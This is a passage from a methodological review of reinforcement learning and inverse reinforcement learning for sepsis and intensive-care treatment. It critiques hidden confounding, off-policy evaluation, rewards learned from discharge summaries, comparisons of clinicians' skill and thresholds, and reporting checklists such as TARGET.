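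In the simulated routes described earlier, a hidden instruction tells the traveller which way to turn. Near a single fork, the method raised the share of matched decisions from 67.9% to 99.6%, with an average size of 1.2. With two forks and a separate instruction for each, the size was 2.7. The *z* values fell into groups that corresponded to the hidden instructions. In the cancer simulator, the size rose from 0.54 to 0.91 and then to 1.65 as the researchers hid more of the patient's condition.

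These results are encouraging because the size was larger when more information was hidden. But it is harder to explain why the size was only 1.1 when a single instruction governed both forks, since each *z* acts near its own reference point and the traveller needs a push at both. Perhaps one reference point covered both forks. Alternatively, because *Q* also receives *z* as an input, the program may have learned to use a small *z* as a label for the route. Benac and colleagues warn that the size is meaningful only if *Q* stays consistent with the reward. Their results tables give accuracy, fit and size, but no measure of that consistency.

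### What the hospital data gave

Benac and colleagues then applied the method to 1,684 stays in MIMIC-IV by adults aged 18 to 80 whose mean arterial pressure had fallen to 65 or below. At each of about 100,000 hourly steps, the clinicians could give a vasopressor, a fluid bolus, both or neither. The team trained three versions of the model, each on a different amount of information.

| Information in the state | Decisions matched by standard IRL | Decisions matched with *z* | Average size of *z* |
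|---|---|---|---|
| Time and 14 clinical variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Time and weakly predictive variables | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

Adding all the clinical variables reduced the size by 59%, while adding only the weakly predictive ones hardly changed it. Benac and colleagues take this as a sign that the measure changes only with information that matters for decisions. That is plausible, but the second comparison is an easy test to pass. The weakly predictive variables improved standard IRL by less than half a percentage point, so they added little information that could have changed the size.

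The rise from 63.2% to 89.4% shows a closer fit to known decisions, not better prediction of new ones. The program chose *z* for each stay using the treatments given in that stay. With 30 reference points and four actions, it had 120 numbers to adjust per stay, while the average stay had only about 59 decisions. The penalty pushes most of the 120 towards zero, but they are still fitted to the same decisions used to calculate the 89.4%. For a new patient, nobody would know *z* in advance. Benac and colleagues compare their result with earlier methods, which matched 50% to 60% of decisions on the same task. That comparison is fair only if those methods could also adjust to each patient's treatments.

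### Does a larger size mean more hidden information?

Even with all the recorded variables, a size of 5.63 remains. Benac and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have relied on bedside assessments and other details that MIMIC-IV lacks. This explanation depends on their assumption that the clinicians were nearly optimal, without which the remaining 5.63 could have several other explanations.

Using the size of *z* to measure hidden information can give a higher value when nothing is hidden, as a small calculation shows. The calculation covers a single decision between two treatments and uses the study's choice rule, in which the probability of a treatment is proportional to exp(*r*/0.3). It fits the shared reward first, then finds how large *z* must be to make each patient's recorded treatment 95% likely. The average size is 0.72 in the earlier example, where an unrecorded blood pressure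 decides between treatments A and B. It rises to 0.88 if nothing is hidden and the doctors choose by tossing a coin.

Differences in style have the same effect. The sepsis guideline allows different approaches to fluid, so half the doctors in a unit might give fluid and half a vasopressor to identical patients. Each stay would then need its own *z*, even though no doctor knew anything the others didn't. Charting a drug an hour late would also increase the size, as would a true mistake.

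The measured size can also be too small. Suppose doctors give vasopressors to patients who look grey, and grey patients nearly always have high lactate. Standard IRL will predict the doses well from lactate and leave little for *z* to explain, even though the doctors were acting on how patients looked. The same could happen if most patients with very high lactate were moving to comfort care. The shared reward would account for the reduction in treatment, and the second phase would freeze that reward. The method therefore measures what the shared reward fails to explain, but doesn't test whether the shared reward is right.

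Benac and colleagues offer the size of the missing information as a guide to how far a dataset can be trusted, but they don't claim to recover it. An analyst who finds that a lot is missing might collect better data or choose a method designed for hidden information. Knowing that 14 standard variables leave so much unexplained is useful for that purpose.

The method would be more informative if analysts checked what the *z* values correlate with. If stays with similar values shared a doctor, the values would probably reflect that doctor's style, which analysts could investigate by comparing doctors. If the stays shared do-not-resuscitate orders or worried comments from nurses, the values would suggest that the model lacked information it should have been given. The researchers could make this check for the simulated routes because they knew the hidden instruction, but they report only averages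 for the hospital data.

### Hiding a vital sign on purpose

In a simulator, an analyst can delete a variable from the data, learn a policy without it, and then run that policy on simulated patients to see what happens. Oberst and Sontag (2019) did this for sepsis in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*. Their simulated patients have four vital signs: heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose. The available treatments are antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation. A patient dies if at least three vital signs are abnormal at once, and goes home when all four are normal and all treatment has stopped. One patient in five has diabetes, which makes glucose fluctuate more.

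The simulated doctors knew everything about their patients. They treated 1,000 patients for up to 20 steps each, following the best possible policy 95% of the time and choosing a random alternative the other 5%. Oberst and Sontag then removed glucose and diabetes from the records, counted how often each treatment led from one state to another, and learned a policy from the counts. The reward was +1 for discharge and −1 for death.

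Weighted importance sampling, the method behind the AI Clinician's published values, and a simulation based on the learned counts both ranked the learned policy above the doctors. But when Oberst and Sontag ran the policy on 1,000 new patients in the full simulator, it did much worse than the doctors. A hospital relying on either estimate would have replaced its doctors' decisions with worse ones.

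To find out why, the researchers asked what would have happened to each recorded patient under the learned policy. Their method assumes that the next state is

*S*′ = the state *j* with the largest value of log *P*(*j*|*s*,*a*) + *g*ⱼ

where the *g*ⱼ are random numbers that represent the patient's luck. The program works out which values of *g* are consistent with what happened to the patient, keeps them, and changes only the treatment. Suppose a patient had a 70% chance of recovering with the recorded treatment, and did recover. If another treatment would have given an 80% chance, the method concludes that the patient would have recovered anyway. If it would have given a 35% chance, the method concludes that the patient would have recovered half the time. Data can't test this assumption about luck, because other assumptions fit the same records and give different answers for individual patients.

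About 10% of the patients died but, according to the model, would most likely have survived under the learned policy. A doctor can check these predictions against each patient's chart. One of these patients had dangerously low glucose at several points, yet the learned policy would have stopped all treatment, and the model predicted a quick discharge. The model had learned that patients with three normal vital signs usually go home when treatment stops, which is true of most patients because glucose problems are uncommon.

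This seems to be a practical way to recover missing information, since it directs reviewers to the charts where the model's errors are likely to matter most. It helps only if the chart contains the missing fact. For example, a reviewer would find a glucose reading but might never learn that the patient had looked grey.

The misleading estimates probably had other causes besides the two hidden variables. Riachi and colleagues report a version of the test in which the learning algorithm had access to every variable. Importance sampling on patients held back from training then came closer to the truth, but the simulation based on learned counts still made the policy look too good. The full simulator has 1,440 states and eight combinations of treatments, or 11,520 pairs, and 1,000 patients provide at most 20,000 steps, an average of fewer than two per pair. In the original test, Oberst and Sontag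 also applied importance sampling to the same patients from whom they had learned the policy, which tends to make it look better than it is. Researchers could measure the harm from hidden information more fairly by repeating the test with and without glucose, using many more patients and a separate group for evaluation.

### Limits and stand-ins for what is missing

If analysts can't recover a hidden factor, they can still estimate how much it could change their conclusions. Namkoong and colleagues compare two patients with identical records and assume that hidden information changes the odds of a treatment by at most a factor Γ. With Γ = 2, if one patient has a 50% chance of receiving antibiotics, the other's chance is between 33% and 67%. The method then calculates the worst value a policy could have, given the records and Γ. In the sepsis simulation described earlier, this method found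 an advantage for early antibiotics until Γ reached 5.6, while a cruder bound stopped finding one at 1.75. The improvement depends on the assumption that hidden information affects only one decision, at a known time. The analyst also has to choose Γ, for example by asking doctors, because it can't be estimated from the records. Even in these simulations, estimation became difficult beyond about ten steps, which is less than two days of care in four-hour steps.

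Another approach, by Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, uses a patient's previous and current readings as proxies for a hidden factor such as frailty. A frail patient and a robust one may look alike now, but their readings will tend to have changed in different ways. The method solves equations that link the readings to the hidden factor to find the reward a new policy would earn. It assumes that the hidden factor carries over from one step to the next, and that certain tables of probabilities in the equations can be inverted. The second assumption fails in their own simulated example, where four recorded health states and two hidden risk profiles make eight combinations, because a table with eight rows and four columns has no inverse. The resulting policy earned about 1.4% more reward than one learned without the correction, but the theory doesn't account for that gain. The correction also applies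 only to the reward, and the method still predicts the patient's next state from the confounded record.

### Learning from discharge summaries

Doctors' notes are the obvious place to look for information missing from the tables. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* used discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a hospital stay, to learn a reward for fluid and vasopressor doses. The data came from 25,370 intensive care stays of patients with sepsis in MIMIC-IV and covered up to 72 hours around the diagnosis. The state had 48 variables, and each step lasted four hours.

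The language model GPT-OSS-120B read each summary and scored the course of treatment from 1 to 5. Patients who died received a 1 or a 2, and survivors received a 3, 4 or 5 depending on how well they recovered. The model also gave each summary a relevance score between 0 and 1, which was higher when the summary described the treatment of sepsis or shock in detail.

The team then trained a neural network to give higher total rewards to courses of treatment with higher scores. In the basic model, the probability that course *i* is better than course *j* is

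*P*(*i* ≻ *j*) = exp(*R*ᵢ) / [ exp(*R*ᵢ) + exp(*R*ⱼ) ]

where *R* is the sum of the rewards over all steps. The training gave each pair of courses a weight equal to the difference in their scores multiplied by both relevance scores. A pair scored 5 and 2, with relevance of 0.9 and 0.8, would have a weight of 2.16. A pair scored 5 and 4, both with relevance of 0.5, would have a weight of 0.25.

Three clinicians independently scored 150 of the summaries. They agreed exactly with the language model 72% of the time and with one another 74% of the time, and nearly all the other scores differed by one point. Agreement on relevance was weaker, at 49% and 52% respectively. In the published example of a relevance score, an excerpt received 0.82 for relevance to sepsis, although it describes a patient with low blood pressure, blocked coronary arteries and two new stents, and mentions no infection.

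On test patients, the learned reward had a correlation of 0.63 with the scores. Compared with a reward based only on survival, it was more closely related to the number of days without organ support (0.48 against 0.38) and to where patients went after discharge (0.59 against 0.41), but less closely related to death (−0.57 against −0.64). When the team shuffled the scores among patients and trained again, these relationships almost disappeared. The learned reward therefore contains information from the summaries about how well patients recovered.

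It is much less certain whether the reward leads to better treatment. The team learned a policy from the reward and measured how far each patient's actual doses were from the policy's recommendations. A one-standard-deviation increase in this distance was associated with 62% higher odds of death, 0.84 fewer days without organ support in the first week, and 7.8 more hours in shock. For a policy learned from a reward based only on survival, the figures were 65%, 0.62 days and 5.1 hours. The team found a similar pattern in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam, though most of the associations with recovery were weaker.

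This is similar to the plot of mortality against dose differences that Gottesman and colleagues criticised. The Singapore team improved on it by adjusting for age, organ failure, lactate and other measures of initial illness. But it measured distance from the policy over the whole record, so patients who got worse after the start would have received more drugs and ended up further from any policy that recommended modest doses. Greater distance from this policy did go with more fluid, by about 61 mL per step, and with more vasopressor. The team interpreted this as a sign that its policy achieved good results with less treatment, but the same pattern would appear if sicker patients needed more treatment. The team used a policy of random doses as its control. A policy of no drugs would have been a harder test, because it also looked good in the earlier plots. The team acknowledges that its results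 are associations and that confounding may remain.

### Do the notes reveal aims or hindsight?

Clinicians write discharge summaries after they know the patient's outcome, so the summaries may omit what a treatment was originally meant to achieve. For example, a doctor might start a high dose of norepinephrine at midnight to keep a patient alive until a surgeon arrives. If the patient dies two weeks later, the summary may describe only shock that did not respond to treatment.

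Under the scoring instructions, this matters most for patients who died. A sudden death "with potentially modifiable elements" gets a 1, while a prolonged or inevitable death gets a 2. Which score a death gets depends partly on how the summary describes it. A doctor who sincerely believes nothing more could have been done will write a different account from a colleague who has doubts, and the treatment in the first account will get the better score. The clinicians' agreement with the language model doesn't resolve this, because both scored the same summaries on the same scale.

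The researchers also chose the scale, deciding that every survivor should score higher than every patient who died, and that a move to hospice or comfort care should normally count as a 3, a poor outcome. Some patients would disagree. A person with advanced cancer who asked for comfort care and then died in hospital without pain may have received exactly the treatment they wanted, yet the highest score available to a patient who died is 2. The summary may well record that wish, but the method counts it as evidence that the treatment went badly. The learned reward therefore combines the doctors' accounts of what happened with the researchers' view of what counts as success.

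Using the summaries also doesn't give the reward network the hidden information. The network receives the same kind of clinical variables as earlier models, plus the doses, and the summary affects only the score for the whole stay. Suppose two patients have the same readings and their doctors reduce the vasopressor at the same time, one because the patient is recovering and the other because the family has chosen comfort care. The summaries would include these reasons and lead to different scores. But the network has no input that distinguishes the two patients at the moment of the decision, so it must give both reductions the same reward.

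Notes written during the stay would be better evidence of aims, because doctors write them before anyone knows the outcome. A plan from the morning round might give a blood pressure target or mention that the family is meeting the team that afternoon. Such notes can also contain justifications, since doctors write them partly for colleagues and for any later dispute, but at least the outcome can't have influenced the reasons they give. The Singapore team suggests using notes from throughout the stay in future work, so that the reward can change over time.

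### What language models and learned simulators add

The language model in the Singapore study reads what doctors wrote, while the one in the sepsis policy mentioned earlier proposes doses. General medical knowledge could help the sepsis model with gaps in the records. For example, the records lack untreated patients with severe shock, but medical textbooks describe what would happen to them. A language model trained on medical text might therefore avoid recommending minimal treatment for the sickest patients.

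However, general knowledge can't replace a missing fact about one patient. A prompt that contains only vital signs and laboratory results leaves out whether the patient looks grey or has refused further treatment. The language model might use its general knowledge to generate questions about such facts, which would be useful at the bedside, but old records don't contain the answers. Off-policy evaluation of the proposed doses has the same weaknesses as before.

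Learned patient simulators raise a similar problem. A simulator fitted to hospital records may generate realistic stays and still be wrong about a new policy, as the counts in the glucose experiment were. Unusually, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos address hidden confounding directly. In their example, the uncorrected model predicted the next hour well, so an analyst who tested it only on the next reading would have approved it, but its errors grew quickly over several hours. The corrected model did better from the second hour onwards.

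Benac and colleagues also mention earlier work in which some of them reversed the usual direction of IRL, assuming that clinicians are nearly optimal and using their choices to infer how patients respond to treatment. If doctors never withhold vasopressors from patients in a certain state, the method can infer that withholding them would go badly, even though the records contain no examples. This can fill gaps in the data, but it makes the resulting simulator depend on why doctors made their choices. If they avoided a treatment because of a bed shortage, the simulator could wrongly show it harming patients.

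A more promising use of language models may be to extract facts from notes written before each decision, such as a nurse's concern or a change in the goals of care, and add them to the state. Minimum-perturbation IRL can test whether this helps. If adding these facts lowered the average perturbation size well below 5.63, but adding facts from another patient's notes didn't lower it, the notes would have supplied some of the information the clinicians used.

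## Can comparing clinicians separate what they value from what they know?

Minimum-perturbation IRL can estimate how much information a record lacks only by assuming that clinicians treated patients nearly optimally. Economists who study doctors' decisions try to test that assumption by comparing clinicians who see similar patients and looking at which sick patients each clinician missed. In some hospitals, patients reach clinicians almost at random, for example because whoever is free takes the next case. Each clinician's patients are then about equally sick on average, even in ways nobody recorded, so differences in decisions and missed cases must come from the clinicians or from chance.

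Under this design, every doctor can still see things that the analyst can't. The design can show how useful a doctor's information was across many patients, but not what the doctor noticed in any one of them.

### Skill and threshold

Skill here means how well a clinician can tell sick patients from well ones. The threshold is the probability of illness at which the clinician starts to treat. If missing a case costs *M* and treating someone needlessly costs *F*, treatment is worthwhile at probability *p* when

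*pM* ≥ (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as *p* ≥ *F* / (*F* + *M*)

A doctor who considers a missed case four times as bad as a needless treatment should treat when the probability of disease is at least 20%. This threshold reflects the doctor's values as long as the doctor judges probabilities correctly.

Suppose Dr Ames and Dr Bell each see 1,000 similar patients, of whom 150 are ill.

| | Dr Ames | Dr Bell |
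|---|---|---|
| Treated | 200 | 300 |
| Ill and treated | 120 | 105 |
| Well and treated | 80 | 195 |
| Ill and missed | 30 | 45 |

If the two were equally skilled and Bell had a lower threshold, Bell would treat more patients and miss fewer. But Bell misses more, so a difference in values alone can't explain the pattern.

An analyst could reach this conclusion without most of the table. Records often show which patients a doctor treated and which ill patients the doctor was later found to have missed, but not which patients the doctor treated needlessly. If each group has *S* ill patients, Ames found *S* − 30 of them and Bell found *S* − 45. Ames therefore found 15 more ill patients with 100 fewer treatments, whatever *S* is.

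The doctors' values are much harder to determine. Of the patients Ames treated, 60% were ill, compared with 3.75% of those left untreated. If Ames applied one threshold consistently, it lies between those figures, so Ames considers a missed case between 0.67 and 26 times as bad as a needless treatment. For Bell the range is 1.9 to 15. The two doctors could have identical values or very different ones.

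To get a narrower answer, the analyst has to assume something about the doctors' impressions. A common choice is to treat each impression as a score that follows a bell curve, with a higher average for ill patients than for well ones and the same spread in both groups. Skill is then the distance between the averages, in standard deviations. Applied to the table, this method gives a skill of 2.16 for Ames and 1.27 for Bell, with thresholds of 23% and 17%. Under these assumptions, Ames considers a missed case 3.4 times as bad as a needless treatment, and Bell considers it 4.9 times as bad. A differently shaped curve would give different values, and the analyst can't tell from these totals which shape is right.

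In the same model, poor skill can itself lead to more treatment. With Bell's skill but Ames's values, a doctor would treat 216 patients and miss 61. A doctor who worries about missing cases and can't tell the doubtful patients apart does best to treat more of them. There is no single correct way to divide Bell's 100 extra treatments between skill and values. If we change skill first, 16 are due to skill and 84 to values. If we change values first, a doctor with Ames's skill and Bell's values treats 234 patients, so 34 are due to values and 66 to skill.

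### Pneumonia, heart attack and blood clots

In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (2022), Chan, Gentzkow and Yu report a pattern like Bell's among radiologists who read chest X-rays for the American veterans' health system. Those who diagnosed pneumonia more often also tended to miss more cases. A case counted as missed if the patient left without a diagnosis and received one soon afterwards. The paper's fitted model suggests that radiologists regard a missed pneumonia as worse than a false diagnosis, and that the less skilled compensate by diagnosing more readily. Differences in skill explain 39% of the variation in diagnoses.

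They also warn against a common use of near-random assignment, in which analysts treat being sent to a stricter or more lenient doctor as a natural experiment on the treatment itself. This method normally assumes that the doctor who treats more would treat everyone the other doctor would. Applying it to Ames and Bell would suggest that 100 extra treatments caused 15 more ill patients to go untreated, which is absurd.

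In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared doctors' decisions to test emergency patients for heart attack with the patients' predicted risk. Doctors tested many patients with low predicted risk and did not test some with high predicted risk who went on to have heart attacks or die. A doctor who is anxious about missing cases might test too many people, and one who wants to avoid needless tests might test too few, but a single risk threshold for testing can't easily explain both. Mullainathan and Obermeyer conclude that the doctors misjudged risk. Their analysis also needed variation in testing that was unrelated to how ill patients were. According to Rambachan's *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2022), they argue that staffing constraints make stress tests more likely on some days of the week than others.

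In *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing*, Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2016) studied CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blockage of a lung artery usually caused by a blood clot. They analysed 1.9 million emergency visits between 2000 and 2009 by patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme that covers older Americans. They assumed that each doctor orders a scan when the patient's risk passes the doctor's own threshold, and used the scan results to find that threshold, without relying on random assignment.

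The reasoning depends on the patients a doctor only just decides to scan. Suppose one doctor scans 100 patients and finds 10 clots, while another scans 200 from a similar group and finds 14. The extra 100 scans found four clots, so the second doctor appears willing to scan at a risk of around 4%. The same subtraction for Ames and Bell gives 100 extra treatments and 15 fewer cases found, which a difference in thresholds alone could not produce. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu therefore object that the model assumes equal diagnostic skill.

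The doctors who scanned the most patients had the lowest share of positive scans. Abaluck and colleagues estimate that 84% of doctors scanned too readily, meaning that their least promising scans cost more than they were worth. If none had done so, doctors would have ordered half as many scans and the net benefit of scanning would have risen by 60%. Choosing patients better would have raised the net benefit by over 300%. Doctors gave too little weight to recognised risk factors in patients' histories and sometimes too much to symptoms. They also scanned Black patients less often than other patients, although Black patients had a higher risk.

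The 84% depends on the researchers' own estimate of what finding a clot is worth, so it does not measure error. A doctor who values finding a clot more than they assumed would count as overtesting but might be acting consistently. The emergency doctors received no direct payment for ordering scans, but fear of being sued could have had the same effect as placing a higher value on finding clots.

Choosing the wrong patients to scan is better evidence of error, since a doctor who wants to find clots has no reason to find fewer with the same number of scans. It is also firmer evidence than that from IRL studies that look for poor decisions, which judged doctors by what most colleagues did. Still, doctors may have had aims other than finding clots. For example, recent cancer treatment is a recognised risk factor, but a doctor might not scan a patient who had it because the patient wanted no further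 treatment. Insurance claims would probably not show this.

### When can a choice be called a mistake?

Rambachan works out what an analyst must assume before calling a decision a mistake. If the decision-maker may have any private information and may weigh the two possible errors in any proportion, the analyst can't identify a mistake from the data. The analyst must also make assumptions that limit both what the decision-maker values and what the unobserved outcomes could have been.

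A made-up case from intensive care shows how they work. On the first morning that a patient passes a breathing test, a doctor decides whether to remove the breathing tube. Removal fails if the tube has to go back in. For patients who stay on the ventilator that day, nobody knows whether removal would have failed.

Suppose the doctor removes the tube from 50 of 100 patients with heart disease, and five removals fail. A colleague with 100 randomly assigned patients of the same kind removes 90 tubes, and eight removals fail. Even if removal would have failed in all ten of the colleague's other patients, the failure rate among such patients would be at most 18 in 100. Five of the first doctor's removals failed, so removal would have failed in at most 13 of the 50 patients kept on the ventilator, or 26%. This holds even if the two doctors would have chosen different patients.

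The first doctor also removes tubes from patients with lung disease, and 30% of those removals fail. If the doctor removes a tube whenever the risk of failure is below some threshold, that threshold must be at least 30%, and so must the average risk among patients who keep the tube. But the heart patients who kept it had an average risk of at most 26%. If the same threshold applies to both groups, the doctor misjudged the risk, because neither private information nor any weighing of the two errors can reconcile these figures.

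That condition is the restriction on values. If a failed removal is more dangerous for someone with heart disease, the doctor has good reason to use a lower threshold for those patients, and the contradiction disappears. Rambachan proves more generally that any choices are consistent with good judgement if every recorded characteristic may affect the decision-maker's values and private information could have been useful. The restriction on unobserved outcomes is just as necessary. Without the colleague's results, we couldn't rule out that removal would have failed for all 50 patients kept on the ventilator, so we couldn't show that any of the doctor's decisions about them were mistaken.

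Rambachan notes that medical studies usually deal with values by assuming that a doctor weighs errors the same way for every patient. That assumption is perhaps reasonable for reading X-rays, where the radiologist only has to say whether pneumonia is present, but much less so when patients want different things from treatment.

Rambachan's own data cover New York City judges' decisions about whether to release defendants before trial. Between 2008 and 2013, at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes about who would fail to appear in court. They reacted too little to the difference between defendants with very low and very high predicted risk. Replacing their decisions with an algorithm's only at those extremes did at least as well as the judges. Replacing every decision could do worse, depending on how one weighs detention against failures to appear. So judges who make mistakes at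 the extremes may still know something useful about the other cases.

### Wrong beliefs that look like values

A doctor who misjudges risk in every patient can be indistinguishable from one with unusual values. Suppose a doctor believes that the odds of illness are *k* times what they really are. The doctor then treats when

*k* × *p*/(1 − *p*) ≥ *F*/*M*, which is the same as *p*/(1 − *p*) ≥ *F*/(*kM*)

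Only the product *kM* affects the decision. A doctor who thinks the odds of pneumonia are twice what they really are will treat the same patients as a doctor who judges the odds correctly but considers a missed case twice as bad as the first doctor does. Telling the first doctor the true frequency of pneumonia might change the decisions, but the second doctor already knows it.

Rambachan's bounds contain the same product. An analyst who assumes that values are equal across groups of patients can compare the groups to estimate how *k* changes between them, as with the judges who reacted too little to risk. This comparison cannot detect an error that is the same size in every group.

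A more direct test is to give the same doctor different information about similar cases and see whether the decisions change. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) experimentally varied the information given to professional radiologists. Contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but on average an AI system's predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings. If the same shadow on an X-ray raises both the radiologist's and the AI system's estimates of disease, counting it as two pieces of evidence exaggerates the risk. In hospital records, the resulting extra diagnoses could look like a greater fear of missing cases.

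### Unequal patients and unseen outcomes

The conclusion about Ames and Bell also depends on whether their patients were equally sick. If 250 of Bell's patients had been ill instead of 150, Bell would have found 205 of them and treated 95 people needlessly. Those figures fit a doctor almost as skilled as Ames, with a score of 2.06 in the bell-curve model. Bell could easily have had more ill patients if a hospital sent Bell its most difficult cases. The balance check described earlier would detect the difference only if it showed in the recorded measurements.

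Missed cases are also hard to count, because a missed pneumonia may clear up by itself or the patient may go to another hospital. Abaluck and colleagues cite an autopsy-based estimate that about half of all pulmonary embolisms go undiagnosed. If Ames's patients were more likely to go elsewhere when they got worse, Ames would seem more skilled than Bell even if the two were equally skilled.

Even with perfect records, 1,000 patients per doctor may be too few. The 95% interval for the difference between 30 and 45 missed cases runs from about 2 fewer to 32 more, so the difference could be due to chance. Abaluck and colleagues left out doctors who had ordered fewer than seven scans in the study's sample, because a doctor's threshold is hard to estimate from so few. This removed about half of all scans.

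### What would intensive care need?

Vasopressor doses, the subject of most of the IRL studies, fit this design badly. A clinician who misses a pneumonia may find out a few days later, but no later test shows whether a patient needed norepinephrine at a particular time. Abaluck and colleagues say their method requires knowing what would have happened to the patients who were not selected. This is easy for scans, because a patient who isn't scanned can't have a positive scan. They contrast scans with warfarin, which is given to prevent strokes, because counting strokes among treated patients doesn't show how many the drug prevented. Vasopressors raise the same problem, since patients may live or die whether or not they receive one.

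Intensive care also involves a long series of decisions by different people. Even if patients are randomly assigned to doctors on admission, the doctor who takes over on the second night treats patients already affected by earlier decisions. A cautious colleague, for example, may have left them with excess fluid. Comparing the two doctors' later decisions would then confuse the second doctor's treatment threshold with the effects of the first doctor's.

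Doctors may also differ in how well they carry out a treatment. Currie and Macleod (2018) separate this procedural skill from diagnostic skill, and find that doctors whose decisions respond more to patients' conditions get better results. In intensive care, a team that is unusually good at managing ventilated patients could reasonably choose ventilation more often. An analyst who ignored differences in procedural skill would attribute that choice to the team's values.

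A better candidate would be a single decision whose result becomes known later. One example is the first decision to remove a breathing tube. Another is whether to start antibiotics immediately for a suspected infection, if every patient has a blood culture whose result arrives after the decision. Cultures miss some infections, but the result would be available for both treated and untreated patients.

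To compare clinicians, a hospital would need a rota fixed without regard to how ill the patients were, and a record of which doctor made each decision, not just which nurse entered it. It would also need many decisions per doctor and a way to follow patients who moved elsewhere. MIMIC is a poor source for this comparison because its dates are shifted and one hospital may have too few doctors who each made the same kind of decision often enough.

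Analysts would need each patient's goals of care to be recorded before the decision, so that they could compare patients who wanted the same thing. A doctor should be slower to remove the breathing tube from a patient who has refused to have it put back but still hopes to survive, and may remove it at once from one who has chosen comfort. If analysts grouped these patients together, a doctor who respected their wishes could appear to be misjudging their risk.

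With all of this in place, the analyst could estimate how much extra time on a ventilator a doctor will accept to avoid one failed removal. The analyst would need another study to learn how the same doctor weighs blood pressure against the dangers of a vasopressor.

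## What do the guidelines ask for, and have studies met them?

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, proposed three questions for anyone reading a study that learns a treatment policy from records:

1. Did the system have all the variables that influenced clinicians' decisions?
2. How many patients could the evaluation really use?
3. Will the system behave as intended with future patients?

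The guidelines appeared in Nature Medicine, which had published the AI Clinician the year before. Three of the seven authors (Komorowski, Faisal and Celi) had helped develop that system, and Doshi-Velez co-wrote some of the IRL studies described earlier. Much of the advice therefore comes from people who had run into these problems in their own work.

### The reasons behind the questions

Clinicians and models both need information about any heart disease a patient has and what happened over the last 24 hours to choose a vasopressor dose well. Missing variables also distort the evaluation through confounding. Gottesman and colleagues warn that adjusting for confounding is much harder for a series of decisions than for a single one. They advise readers to watch for possible confounders but offer no test for missing variables.

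As the AI Clinician dispute showed, the evaluation relies on patients whose treatment happened to match the new policy, so the usable sample is much smaller than the database. In the earlier example, a policy that agreed with clinicians on 70% of decisions matched only about 1% of patients over 13 steps. At 95% agreement, it would match about half, but a policy that close to current practice may have little room to improve on it. Gottesman and colleagues conclude that learning from records is most reliable for refining current practice and less reliable for discovering new treatments.

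Even with complete data and a perfect evaluation, a badly chosen reward can lead to bad treatment. For example, a system rewarded only for reaching a blood pressure target might cause long-term harm by giving too much vasopressor. Gottesman and colleagues therefore want clinicians to help define the reward, and researchers to inspect what the policy recommends. They also warn that errors in recording or processing the data can mislead the algorithm. The time steps discussed earlier are one such risk. *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* examined it using a navigation task and a diabetes simulator. A policy may also fail at another hospital, or at the same hospital a year later if standard treatment has changed.

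These questions help find weaknesses, but they don't set a minimum sample size or specify how to report a study. Later standards are more specific.

### Describing the trial that nobody ran

Smit, Krijthe and colleagues (2023), in *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, reviewed 79 studies of treatments that change over time, 31 of which used reinforcement learning. Komorowski was a co-author of this review too. It makes five recommendations:

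- Study a decision that doctors actually face. Whether to give a diuretic in the first two days is less useful to know than when to give one during the stay.
- Describe the randomised trial that would have answered the question, known as the target trial.
- Use a method suited to treatments that change over time.
- Think about unrecorded confounders, with the help of experts and causal diagrams, and estimate how much bias they could cause.
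- Check that enough patients received the treatments under comparison.

The choice of method matters because each treatment changes the measurements that influence the next treatment. A vasopressor at noon raises the blood pressure at one o'clock, which affects the next dose. Analysts who ignore the one o'clock reading miss a reason for that next dose, but adjusting for the reading in an ordinary regression removes part of the noon dose's effect. Weighting methods can avoid both errors when the record is complete. Seventeen of the reviewed studies reported results with and without an adjustment for this problem, and in three of them the estimated effect changed direction.

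Smit and colleagues recommend combining databases to increase sample size, but point out that this helps only if the added patients received the treatments under study. Like the 2019 guidelines, they also suggest staying closer to what physicians already do.

A target trial specifies who is eligible, which treatments to compare, when follow-up starts and ends, what outcome to measure and how to analyse the data. Writing this down can reveal errors unrelated to missing variables. Suppose an analyst counts patients as treated if they received albumin, a protein given with intravenous fluid, at any time in their first three days. Someone who dies on the first morning has little chance to receive it and will usually count as untreated. Albumin will then seem to save lives because patients had to survive long enough to get it. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* demonstrates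 this error, called immortal time bias, in MIMIC-IV patients with sepsis.

The same work compared its estimates with the results of randomised trials of albumin, and recovered those results as it added confounders chosen with expert knowledge. This is one of the better checks available because it tests the method against a known answer. But it requires an existing trial, and a set of confounders that works for albumin may not be enough for vasopressors.

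Reporting rules for such studies followed in 2025. In *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*, Cashin, Hansford and colleagues set out a 21-item checklist called TARGET. The EQUATOR Network, which catalogues reporting guidelines, lists it as published in both JAMA and the BMJ. Researchers must describe each part of the target trial alongside how they reproduced it with the data, and state the assumptions they needed because nobody randomised the patients. Cashin and colleagues advise against the phrase "emulated trial", since readers might mistake the study for an actual trial.

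TARGET covers trials that compare groups from a single starting point, with adjustment for differences at that point. Evaluating a policy that revises vasopressor doses every hour also requires adjustment for what happens after that point, so the checklist only partly fits. TARGET is also a reporting standard, so a study could follow every item and still be badly confounded.

The most specific checklist for reinforcement learning comes from Rhee, whose stroke study showed an apparent benefit disappearing when the reward was adjusted for prognosis. It has six steps:

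1. Confirm the policy's value with fitted Q-evaluation, and don't rely on the algorithm's own estimate if it is at least twice as high.
2. Use importance sampling only if the effective sample is at least 10% of the patients.
3. Calculate an E-value for unrecorded confounding.
4. Subtract each patient's predicted outcome from the reward and see whether the benefit remains.
5. Compare the result with methods outside reinforcement learning.
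6. Check whether the findings hold in subgroups.

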